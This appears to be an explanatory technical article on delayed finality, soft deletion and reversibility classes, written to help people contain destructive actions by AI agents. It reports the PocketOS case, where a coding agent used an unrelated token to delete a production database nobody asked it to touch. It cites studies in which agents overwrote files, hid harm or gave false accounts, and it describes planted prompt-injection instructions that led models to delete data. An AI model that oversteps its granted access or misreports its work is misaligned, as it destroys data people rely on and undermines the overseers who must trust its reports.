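# Delayed finality: keeping AI agents' destructive actions reversible until people review them

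## What makes an agent's deletion final

Delayed finality is a software design in which a destructive action takes visible effect at once but becomes final only after a set time or a person's decision. A destructive action removes, overwrites or makes unusable some state that someone may still need. The action becomes final once nobody can restore the previous state. The recycle bin is a familiar example. When a user deletes a file, it leaves its folder, but the disk keeps the contents until someone empties the bin.

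AI agents now delete files, databases and cloud resources for the people who run them, often through interfaces that have no recycle bin.

### How a request becomes a deletion

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out through tools. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment where these run. The model only produces text. To delete something, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the harness, which is an ordinary program, may ask the user to approve the call. It then runs the call and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next one. A session can go through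 hundreds of these rounds.

On a local machine, an agent's commands run with the user's privileges. To act on a cloud service, the agent sends a request with a token, a string of characters that proves the sender has permission. The service checks the token and carries out the request. The request doesn't show what task the agent was working on or whether anyone wanted the deletion.

An agent's action space is every operation it can carry out with the tools and credentials it can reach. This often includes more than the agent's owner had in mind. An agent that can run shell commands can read any file its user account can read, and if one of those files holds a token, the action space also includes everything the token permits.

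A deleted file can vanish from its folder, or an application can lose its database, before the data itself is destroyed. The length of any delay depends on the service. NetApp, a storage vendor, by default keeps a deleted volume (a virtual disk) in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours. Amazon's Recycle Bin, which AWS's *Welcome* (2026) documents, holds deleted volumes for a period the customer sets. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns customers that they cannot undo the deletion of a volume on Akamai's cloud.

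People also misread the delay before a deletion becomes final. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon, a customer of the hosting company Railway, saw that deleted volumes still appeared in listings, reported that the deletions were failing, and kept repeating the commands. The deletions had worked, but Railway was holding the volumes for 48 hours before destroying them.

### The PocketOS deletion

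Railway did not always hold them. Both the company and the customer concerned have published accounts of the case that changed its practice.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and in April 2026 Railway hosted its database. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it carried authority over everything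 else too. The agent then sent a single volumeDelete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. The request contained the identifier of the volume that held the live production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply as a confession. In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. That may well be right, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce an explanation whether or not it is accurate. The token, the request and the missing database are better evidence of what happened. The agent's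 prompt also contained rules against irreversible commands, but no mechanism enforced them, and Crane concluded that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API carried out the same deletion immediately. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* had warned that the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". In the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab calls the API path a legacy endpoint and explains that deployment scripts had long relied on calls running as soon as they arrived.

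Customers had already lost data this way. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer's database would not start because two volumes were mounted at the same path. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one with volumeDelete, but deleted the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Nothing in the post suggests that an agent was involved. Three days before that, another customer had asked for help after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted an entire project with its databases (thwu1, 2026, *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*). That customer found no restoration email, and the thread ends without a recovery.

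The call at PocketOS also appeared to delete the backups. Crane understood that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, and cited a line still in Railway's *Backups* documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab describes a milder outcome, in which the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the interface. PocketOS could not tell which had happened, and the newest backup it could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent signups were missing from the restored database but remained in the payment system, which kept billing them.

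PocketOS went without its current data for about two days. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion and before any recovery, so the "30 hours" in later reports measures the time from the deletion to his post, not the length of the outage. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News, places his announcement of the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement with a stamp of Monday 27 April, which a time-zone difference would explain. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, and his Saturday post already quotes a reply from Cooper, so the 30 minutes must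 count from a later contact.

Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups off-site for every customer, in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab cites these to explain why the data survived, though he does not specify which copy the engineers restored. By the strict definition, the deletion never became final, but nobody at PocketOS could have known that. No interface offered an undo, and a customer with the same kind of loss eleven days earlier had heard that the data was gone for good. The recovery depended on copies that Railway kept for another purpose and, it seems, on a chief executive's attention after a post with millions of views. Under delayed finality, the operator promises in advance that a deletion can be reversed.

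Railway made that promise the same week in *Changelog #0288*, which announced that volume deletions over the API now soft-delete for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Soft-deleted data is marked as deleted and hidden from normal use but remains recoverable. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. When muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported replacing a production volume by accident on 7 May, the answer was that the 48 hours covered a volume the customer had deleted but not one the customer had wiped.

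Crane and Railway disagreed about the token. Crane called every Railway token "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had account-wide scope because the creation page made the broadest choice the easiest. Both positions have some merit. A project token limited to the test environment might well have saved the production database. But PocketOS wanted the token only for managing domains, and none of the three token types Abdelwahab lists is restricted to that.

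### The scale of the damage

Zhong and colleagues, most of them at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, conducted what they describe as the first systematic study of how coding agents misuse access to local files. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. (The PocketOS incident falls outside the study because it happened in April and in a cloud service.) Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues (where users report software faults), 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed their labels by hand on 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

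The sample contains 158 reports of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 flaws with no demonstrated impact. The harm figures exclude the 83 flaws, leaving 207 reports.

Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with stubs, cut files to zero bytes or replaced real data with generated data. A recycle bin would not save these files, because overwritten files never pass through one. Deletions made up 39%, including some of whole drives or home directories, and leaks of secrets such as access keys made up the remaining 17%. In 42% of reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder.

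Zhong and colleagues also recorded how the agent reacted, when the report described it. In 68% of those cases the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for instance by presenting invented test results. A safeguard that depends on the agent to report the harm would therefore have missed most of these cases. Users did better, noticing the harm at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known.

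Among reports where recoverability was known, 40% described harm that the user could not reverse (23% a total loss and 17% a partial one). Another 31% described harm that was easy to fix, typically from version control, which stores earlier states of code. The other 29% described harm that took substantial effort to fix.

These shares of reports cannot show how often agents destroy data, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Cursor for 37, but that may only reflect how many people use each product or where they complain. People have more reason to report a permanent loss than a file they recovered in a minute, which probably inflates the 40%. Unnoticed losses rarely get reported, which may lower it.

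A report also describes the outcome only as it stood at the time of writing. Crane's post, taken alone, describes a permanent partial loss. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of a random sample of 998,481 tool calls through the company's public API, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. The sample covers one provider over a few months, and Claude classified the calls. The figure is not a count of deletions, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. A classifier working from single calls also probably couldn't judge volumeDelete reliably, because the same request had no undo on 24 April and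 a 48-hour undo a week later.

### Approval, sandboxes and backup

Prior approval puts a person's decision before the action: the harness shows the command and waits. When it works it prevents the harm entirely, outage included, and delayed finality cannot do that. With a 48-hour window PocketOS would still have gone offline, though perhaps for minutes. Approval is also what remains for leaked secrets and sent emails, where an undo has nothing to restore. (YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, uses both: it holds an agent's changes for later review and can ask before the agent reads a sensitive file.)

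Approval is difficult because the person has to predict the effect from the command. A prompt before the PocketOS call would have shown volumeDelete and a string of letters and digits, and the approver would have needed to know which database the call would affect. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which uninformative prompts contributed to the misuse, and 80 in which users had switched to approving everything automatically, largely because they were tired of prompts. The effect is often easier to recognize after a deletion, because the site is down.

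A sandbox confines an agent to certain files or systems but does not protect what is inside that boundary, so the agent can still delete every project file it has permission to edit. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, so most of the harnesses that Zhong and colleagues examined either leave the sandbox off by default or offer to rerun a blocked command without it. Delayed finality leaves the agent's available actions unchanged but keeps the destructive ones reversible until people review them.

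Boundaries can also fail to contain an agent. PocketOS's test environment was a boundary of sorts, but a token in a stray file let the agent cross it. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that in September 2026 Claude Code was told to modify only a test copy but deleted roughly 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds. Cross attributes the deletion to a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, which obscured where the copy ended.

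Restoring an ordinary backup loses any changes made since it was taken, which for PocketOS would have meant losing three months of reservations. A soft-deleted volume, by contrast, holds the data as it stood when the deletion happened. A backup also helps only if the deletion cannot also erase it. Railway tells its database customers that volume backups protect against data mistakes, "not against deleting the volume itself".

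Backups and delayed finality can be hard to tell apart. In November 2026, a law professor, William Baude, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes to an agent asked to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also reported the loss. According to Cross, Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox, the file-storage service, had a version history that the agent could not alter. An earlier version works like a backup, but Dropbox keeps it automatically when a file is changed or deleted, which is closer to delayed finality.

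Delayed finality does not replace backups. The retention window is the time between a deletion and the earliest permitted purge, which permanently destroys the data. Some losses are discovered only after this window closes. A fire or disk failure can also destroy a soft-deleted volume during the window if the volume stays on its original hardware.

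## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

To delay finality, a designer first needs a list of the actions the agent can perform and what reversing each one would require. The list has to cover the agent's credentials as well as its listed tools, as the token in the PocketOS case showed.

### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. First, a version history or a copy made beforehand must hold the full prior state. Second, the principal (the person or program whose authority is in question) must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

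An action can fail these conditions even if the old data survives. An audit log may record the old value of every field without giving anyone a way to restore it. PocketOS could not itself restore the data from Railway's off-site copies, so the deletion was not restorable in this sense.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the choice of principal. For example, a customer might be able to undo a deletion for 48 hours when the agent can't. For delayed finality, what the customer can undo matters more, because a person is supposed to be able to reverse what the agent did. The inventory should therefore list who can restore each item.

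### The five reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. The examples below come from their tests of tools for the version-control program Git and the small database engine SQLite.

- R0, no effect: nothing outside the agent changes. One example is a tool that displays the changes selected for the next Git commit.
- R1, restorable: all three conditions hold. Making a Git commit is R1 in their registry, because a "soft reset" removes the commit and leaves the files as they were.
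- R2, compensable: a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a known, limited cost. Creating a database table is R2. Dropping the table removes it, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite keeps an empty internal table behind.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. The class also takes in changes to access, credentials and availability. A Git reset that clears the selection for the next commit is R3, because someone may have selected only part of a file and Git does not put that partial selection back.
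- R4, irreversible: the action discloses something, destroys it beyond recovery or has some other consequence that nobody can recall or offset. Writing to the SQLite database is R4, since the tool commits each change before it returns and leaves nothing to roll back.

The suggested policy lets an agent take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it notifies someone afterwards. It must ask before any R2 action that doesn't fit a budget approved in advance, and before every R3 action. It may never take an R4 action on its own authority. The software released with the paper is simpler. By default, it asks before R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the permissions the agent's application already applies.

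An action with several effects is classed by the effect that is hardest to undo. Posting a public message is R4 even if the author can delete it, because people may already have read it. Any call to an unrecognised tool is also R4. Rules can lower a call's class based on its arguments, such as when an argument makes a file-editing tool only preview the edit.

A deployment can also lower an action's class by saving the prior state before the call. The SQLite write becomes R1 if the deployment first copies the affected rows, confirms the copy and can restore it. If the copy fails, the write keeps its original class. The class therefore depends on the system around the tool, which designers can often change to make an action easier to undo. Disclosure is an exception because restoring saved data doesn't remove what people have already learned.

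### How far to trust the labels

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools. Of the tools, 333 are R0, 31 are R1, 18 are R2, 39 are R3 and 115 are R4. Waghmare and Sufi labeled the tools with AI assistance and describe the labels as draft judgments. The 20 servers are not a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about tools in general.

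Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. He gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 R1 tools. He kept only one at R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

The review was not independent and contained mistakes of its own, so the 51% match is not an accuracy rate. But the near-disappearance of R1 should worry a designer, since R1 is the class in which the agent changes something first and people hear about it afterwards. Much of the disagreement concerned whether an outsider might observe a change and who would perform the recovery. Even the Git commit turned out to need a qualification: if a merge is pending, the soft reset brings back the files but not Git's record of the merge. (The same paper's experiments on restoring files that someone else has since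 edited found further ways for an undo to do damage.)

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two public benchmarks: AgentDojo, which tests attacks on agents, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could tie 29 of those successes to a specific action.

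Their guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a crude rule of asking before every write would have caught 18. The guard caught the other 11 only because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read any data, since a web address can carry information out. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18, the same as the crude rule. On the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the crude rule 1,895 times. Saving files before the agent appended to them would have removed only one of those 1,904 prompts.

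The replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, because nobody reran the agents. On this evidence, though, the classes don't reduce the number of approvals compared with asking before every write. But they do help a designer see which kind of protection a tool needs.

### What MCP's hints mean

Many tools already carry some labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The read-only hint means the tool does not modify its environment. The destructive hint applies only to tools that do modify it, and separates changes that delete or overwrite from changes that add. The MCP documentation for C# programmers defines a "false" value as a tool that "performs only additive updates". The other two hints cover whether repeating a call has any further effect and whether the tool deals with outside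 parties. If a server omits the hints, an application is supposed to assume the worst, including that the tool is destructive.

The hints don't indicate whether an action can be undone. The correct destructive hint for Railway's volumeDelete was "true" both before and after Railway added the 48-hour undo. A tool that sends email adds a message and removes nothing, so its developer could fairly mark it non-destructive, even though a sent email usually can't be recalled. The hints also can't record how long deleted data is kept, who can restore it, or what compensating action is available and what it would take. People still read the hints as describing reversibility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says the destructive hint means that "the tool performs irreversible actions".

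To measure the gap, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that deal with outside parties became R4. Among the rest, additive tools became R1 and destructive ones became R3. No combination of hints produces R2. They could verify the hints for 481 tools. The translation disagreed with the registry on 118 of these, giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33.

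In 61 cases, the disagreement changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval. The hints would have triggered 41 prompts that the registry did not require and skipped 20 that it did. Ten of those 20 were for tools that the registry lists as irreversible but the server marks as read-only. Since the registry labels are drafts, someone would have to examine each of the ten tools to learn which label is wrong.

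A server's developers can also set its hints carelessly or dishonestly. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for programmers, says that applications should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

Many tools have no hints at all. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of registered servers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a larger census of 98,291 tools, found none on 26%. But a single publisher supplied 45% of those tools and filled in every hint on each of them. Without that publisher, 47% had none. Only about 3% of all the tools in the census were explicitly marked as destructive.

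The application that runs the agent, which MCP calls the host, may ignore the hint, even though the MCP project describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits and found that the destructive hint had no effect by default on 39 of them. Some prompted for confirmation even before ordinary calls, but most never did.

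Some servers require an argument such as "confirm=true" before they delete anything, but the model fills in the arguments. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete a note without mentioning the confirmation argument. Models supplied the argument themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts to delete the note.

### Why names mislead

An assessor without good labels might search the tool list for words like "delete" and "drop". Yao and colleagues wrote a program that did roughly this and also checked each tool's hints, description and confirmation code. In 40 code repositories examined in full, they counted 319 destructive tools, of which the program flagged 54. The program found only 188 of the 319, because developers had registered the others in unusual ways, and it flagged fewer than a third of those it found. The true total may be somewhat lower than 319,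 since human checkers judged a few of the "destructive" actions reversible or harmless.

Overwriting is probably the most important thing such a search misses. Tool names like write_file and update_record sound constructive, but overwriting was the most common damage in Zhong and colleagues' reports. Truncation, which cuts a file short or empties it, can be even harder to spot. A shell command that only prints text will empty an existing file if the agent redirects its output to that file.

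Revoking access to data can make it unusable even though nothing is deleted. Restoring access later doesn't recover the time a customer or colleague lost while locked out, and the agent may lack the authority to restore it by then.

Changing a retention setting destroys nothing immediately, but it can make reversible deletions irreversible. If an agent shortens a retention window from thirty days to one, the service may purge tonight what someone deleted last week and expected to be able to recover. An assessor should rate such a change at least as severely as the worst deletion it affects.

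Database queries are hard to classify because one tool can accept almost any instruction. A query that begins with SELECT normally reads data, but it can call a stored function that deletes rows. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not accept the opening word as proof that a query is read-only. They advise that any rule lowering a tool's class should match a narrow form known to be safe, since a rule that looks for alarming keywords will miss some destructive queries. A database account without write permission is better protection than inspecting the query's text, although a function that runs with its owner's rights may still change data.

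A tool with a harmless name can also have an option that is easy to miss. During the registry review, the AI assistant proposed R0 for browser_find, which searches a web page, and missed that the tool can write its output to a file. Closing a browser tab has no fixed class. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered unsaved text from a richer editor.

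### Looking for an inverse

A label fixed in advance can't reflect the state of the data when a call arrives. The system in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a way to undo each call. For every tool that changes data, a person first records which other tool would undo it and whether the undo is exact, works only while some condition holds, or leaves a loss such as a cancellation fee. The person also marks tools that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system.

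Before the agent makes a change, POLAR assembles a sequence of undo steps from these entries and checks the conditions against the current database. Each step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. An exact undo scores w, the author's confidence in the entry. An undo with a loss scores w × (1 − loss), and a step with no undo scores 0. The score of a whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

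In the main experiment, POLAR blocked any call for which it found no complete undo sequence scoring at least 0.80. It never tests whether the sequence would work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on the retail tasks. In retail, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returning or exchanging delivered orders, which customers may well have wanted to do.

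With one small model on the airline tasks, refusing nearly every change seems to have worked about as well as looking for an inverse, which raises doubts about whether the search itself helped. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact undos, and because the airline entries contained none, it refused nearly every change. That version gained 0.087 in task reward, against 0.080 for the full system. Task reward also doesn't measure harm prevented. For delayed finality, the more promising use of such a lookup would be to decide when to save the old state before proceeding, which the experiments did not cover.

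Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, take a more formal approach to a related problem, in which a user changes their mind while the agent is working. They divide actions into four types:

- An idempotent action does not change the outside world.
- A reversible action a has an inverse a⁻¹, and performing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action leads to an acceptable state.
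- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

The term "idempotent" can mislead here. In MCP's hints, as in most of computing, it means that repeating an action has no further effect, and Trofimov and Novikov point out that deletion is idempotent in that sense. Anyone who confuses the two uses of the term could put deletion in the same category as reading.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if a completed compensable action conflicts with the user's new request, some cost is unavoidable, and that a conflicting irreversible action makes the request impossible to satisfy in full. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result is useful in practice because a better model or planner cannot improve either outcome after the fact. The improvement has to come from the tools, through reversible defaults, compensating operations and irreversible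 steps placed as late as possible.

They also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The ratio is easy to compute from an inventory but can be badly misleading, because an agent with 19 reading tools and volumeDelete scores 0.95. The four types also have no counterpart to R3, where the data still exists but getting it back depends on someone else, as it did for PocketOS. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is more useful for an inventory meant to support recovery.

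### Compensation and sagas

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the exact previous state. A refund returns the money, but the original payment and the refund both stay on the statement, and the fee may not be returned.

The standard method comes from database research. A database transaction normally completes in full or has no effect, but a long one slows down other transactions while it is open. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which breaks a long transaction into short ones, each with a compensating operation. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps.

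*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) uses compensating actions to undo the work of agents, whose steps nobody knows in advance. RAC intercepts each tool call and logs it as pending, then as completed or failed. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC undoes the completed calls in reverse order. To undo book_flight, for example, it looks up the compensating tool, cancel_flight, and calls it with the confirmation reference from the original result. It then reports to the agent what it has undone.

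The pairs can come from the developer's settings or from an extra annotation that Perera and colleagues added to MCP. If both are missing, RAC has a language model guess them. In one of their tests, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was rigged to fail, so the correct outcome was to cancel the other two. When a language model guessed the pairs, RAC did this in two of three runs using Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three using GPT-5.4. The alternatives they compared did no better. Three runs are very few, but compensation is meant for exactly this case, where earlier actions must be undone because a later one failed.

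When RAC finds no pair, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which is more dangerous than the guessing. Perera and colleagues explain that a command that prints text has no "unprint", and that stopping with an error each time would interfere with normal work. But an irreversible deletion has no compensating tool either, so RAC would treat it as harmless and skip it during a rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's default is safer because it treats an unrecognised tool as R4 until someone establishes otherwise. A developer can then list the harmless tools explicitly.

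RAC also needs to notice that something went wrong. The PocketOS deletion succeeded as a tool call, so nothing would have triggered a rollback unless a separate check had recognised the result as a mistake. (RAC supports such checks, in the form of prompts that the user writes.)

Compensation can go wrong even when the right pair is on file. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice and gets no reply. If the agent doesn't check whether the payment went through, it may give money away by refunding a payment that never happened, or pay twice by retrying one that succeeded. They note that RAC doesn't protect against either mistake. The fix has to come from the payment service, which can offer a way to look up the outcome or a key that lets it recognise a repeated request.

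Some compensations are only partial. In another of their examples, an agent with €1,500 for a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. And if a supplier has already acted on an offer that the agent later withdraws, no compensating action by the agent can undo what the supplier did.

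### Delaying dispatch

A designer can delay messages, payments and disclosures instead of trying to reverse them. Unlike a soft delete, which takes visible effect immediately, delayed dispatch sends nothing to the outside party until a set time has passed or a person has decided.

A send queue is the simplest form. The agent calls its email tool, the tool stores the message, and a separate process sends it ten minutes later unless someone removes it first. The tool should return the status "queued", because an agent that treats the message as sent may act on a reply deadline or tell a customer to check their inbox. A publishing tool can work the same way by saving a private draft for a person to publish.

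Card payments already have the necessary two steps. When a merchant authorises a payment, the customer's bank reserves the amount. The merchant then either captures the payment, which collects the money, or cancels the authorisation. An agent could therefore have permission to authorise payments while a person approves each capture. The customer cannot spend the reserved money during the wait, and the authorisation eventually expires, so a slow reviewer may lose the sale.

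Any action that depends on a held action must also be held. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that provisionally reserves a room while another branch of its work sends invitations naming the room. If the agent then cancels the reservation, the invitations are wrong. They also point out that separate services offer no general way to release several irreversible effects together. A crash halfway through the queue can leave a customer charged for an order that was never placed.

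In some work, delay defeats the purpose. An agent negotiating a price can't learn how the other side will respond until it sends an offer, so the designer has to rely on limits set beforehand, such as a maximum price, or on approval of each offer. A send queue also covers only the channels that go through it. An agent that can fetch arbitrary web addresses can still leak data by putting it in an address, which is why Waghmare and Sufi's guard treated web browsing as risky.

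The table below assigns a mechanism to each class. R4 takes three rows because lost data, weakened retention and outside effects need different treatment.

| Class | Typical actions | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a file; viewing changes in Git | Let the agent proceed, with permissions that make writing impossible |
| R1, restorable | Committing code; deleting a volume that the customer can restore for 48 hours | Let the agent proceed, notify the owner and keep the prior state for a fixed retention window |
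| R2, compensable | Creating a table; making a refundable booking | Log the call with its compensating action, cap the cost and check the outcome before compensating |
| R3, hard to recover | Revoking access; replacing credentials | Ask a person first and record the old settings along with who can restore them |
| R4, destroys data | Overwriting or deleting without a copy | Change the tool to soft-delete or to save the old state first, then reassess its class; until then, withhold it |
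| R4, weakens retention | Shortening a retention window; purging deleted data | Keep the operation out of the agent's action space |
| R4, reaches outsiders | Sending messages; making payments; publishing | Hold in a queue, as a draft or as an uncaptured payment until a person decides or a set delay ends |

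## Turning deletion into two steps with tombstones and soft delete

A deletion is reversible when the delete tool only marks the data as deleted and a separate operation destroys it later. Storage systems do this in several ways, some of which keep a record of the deletion but not the data.

### The life of a deleted item

API Design's *Soft deletion & request validation*, a lesson on a teaching site for programmers, follows a task in a project-management service from deletion to purge. While the task is active, its delete_time field is empty. A delete request fills in that field and sets a second date, after which the service may purge the task. The service then omits the task from ordinary lists and refuses to edit it, but keeps its row in the database. An undelete request clears both dates and restores the task with its name and contents intact. Otherwise, a background job that runs every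 hour or so permanently removes the row once the second date has passed.

The task has gone from active to marked, hidden, restorable and finally purged. Marking takes a single write, but hiding is more fragile because every query that reads the table has to skip the marked rows. The task is restorable only if the system supports an undelete request and someone has permission to use it.

Google's API design standard *Soft delete* keeps soft-deleted items out of lists by default, but lets a caller who knows an item's identifier look it up and see whether it is soft-deleted or permanently deleted.

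### Why a replicated database writes its deletions down

Cassandra is a database that keeps copies of the same data, called replicas, on several machines. Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* explains its approach with an example in which three machines each hold a value A, and one is offline when a delete request arrives. If the other two simply erase A, then once the third comes back, Cassandra's repair process compares the replicas and finds A on only that machine. The process can't distinguish a deleted value from one that two machines failed to receive, so it copies A back to both. Cassandra's developers call data that returns this way a zombie.

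To prevent this, Cassandra treats a deletion as new data. It writes a tombstone with the time of the deletion, and queries ignore any value older than the tombstone. When the third machine returns, repair copies the tombstone to it, and A stays deleted everywhere.

Tombstones take up space, so Cassandra eventually discards them too. It keeps each one for a grace period, ten days by default, and can then remove it during compaction, the routine merging of data files. The grace period gives an offline machine time to return and receive the tombstone. A machine that returns on day eleven may hold the only remaining record of A, and repair will then spread the deleted value back to the others.

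DataStax's *How is data deleted?* therefore advises running repair on any machine that has recovered, and on every table at least once per grace period. According to AxonOps, the grace period must exceed the longest expected downtime plus the time between repairs. With the default ten days and weekly repairs, downtime must stay under three days.

None of this guarantees that deleted data can be restored. The ten-day grace period applies to the tombstone, and the data it covers may disappear much sooner. According to Pythian's *Examining the lifecycle of tombstones in Apache Cassandra*, a compaction that includes both the data and its tombstone will remove the data but keep the tombstone until the grace period ends. An assessor who reads that a vendor keeps tombstones for ten days should also ask how long the vendor keeps the data and who can restore it.

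Tigris, a storage company, uses separate mechanisms to stop deleted files from reappearing by accident and to let customers restore them. *Extending immutability* (Iaso, 2026) describes a case in which an agent writes a new version of a file in Chicago at time 15, and a user deletes the file in Virginia at time 25. The write reaches Virginia after the deletion and would bring the file back, but Tigris compares it with the tombstone and drops it because it isn't strictly newer than the deletion. If the customer has turned on soft deletion, Tigris moves a deleted file's metadata, which records where its contents are, into a separate area, and a restore request moves it back. Deleting a file of the same name three times leaves three entries to choose from.

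### Delete markers in object storage

Amazon's S3 stores files as objects in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, if a bucket has versioning turned on and a delete request gives only an object's name, S3 adds a delete marker, which becomes the object's current version. Ordinary reads then return a "not found" error, and ordinary lists leave the object out. The older versions stay until someone removes them individually or an expiry rule does, and until then a caller can still read one by supplying its version identifier.

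The same command can either soft-delete an object or purge a version of it, depending on one optional argument. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* warns that a delete request that includes a version identifier permanently destroys that version. Only the bucket's owner or a user with specific authorization can delete a version (AWS), so a designer can withhold that permission from the agent.

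The usual way to undelete an object is to remove its delete marker, which makes an older version current again, as AWS's *Managing delete markers* describes. But the marker has its own version identifier, so removing it requires permission to delete specific versions, and an agent with that permission could also destroy the older versions. The agent could instead read the old version and write it back as a new one, or call a small service that can only remove delete markers.

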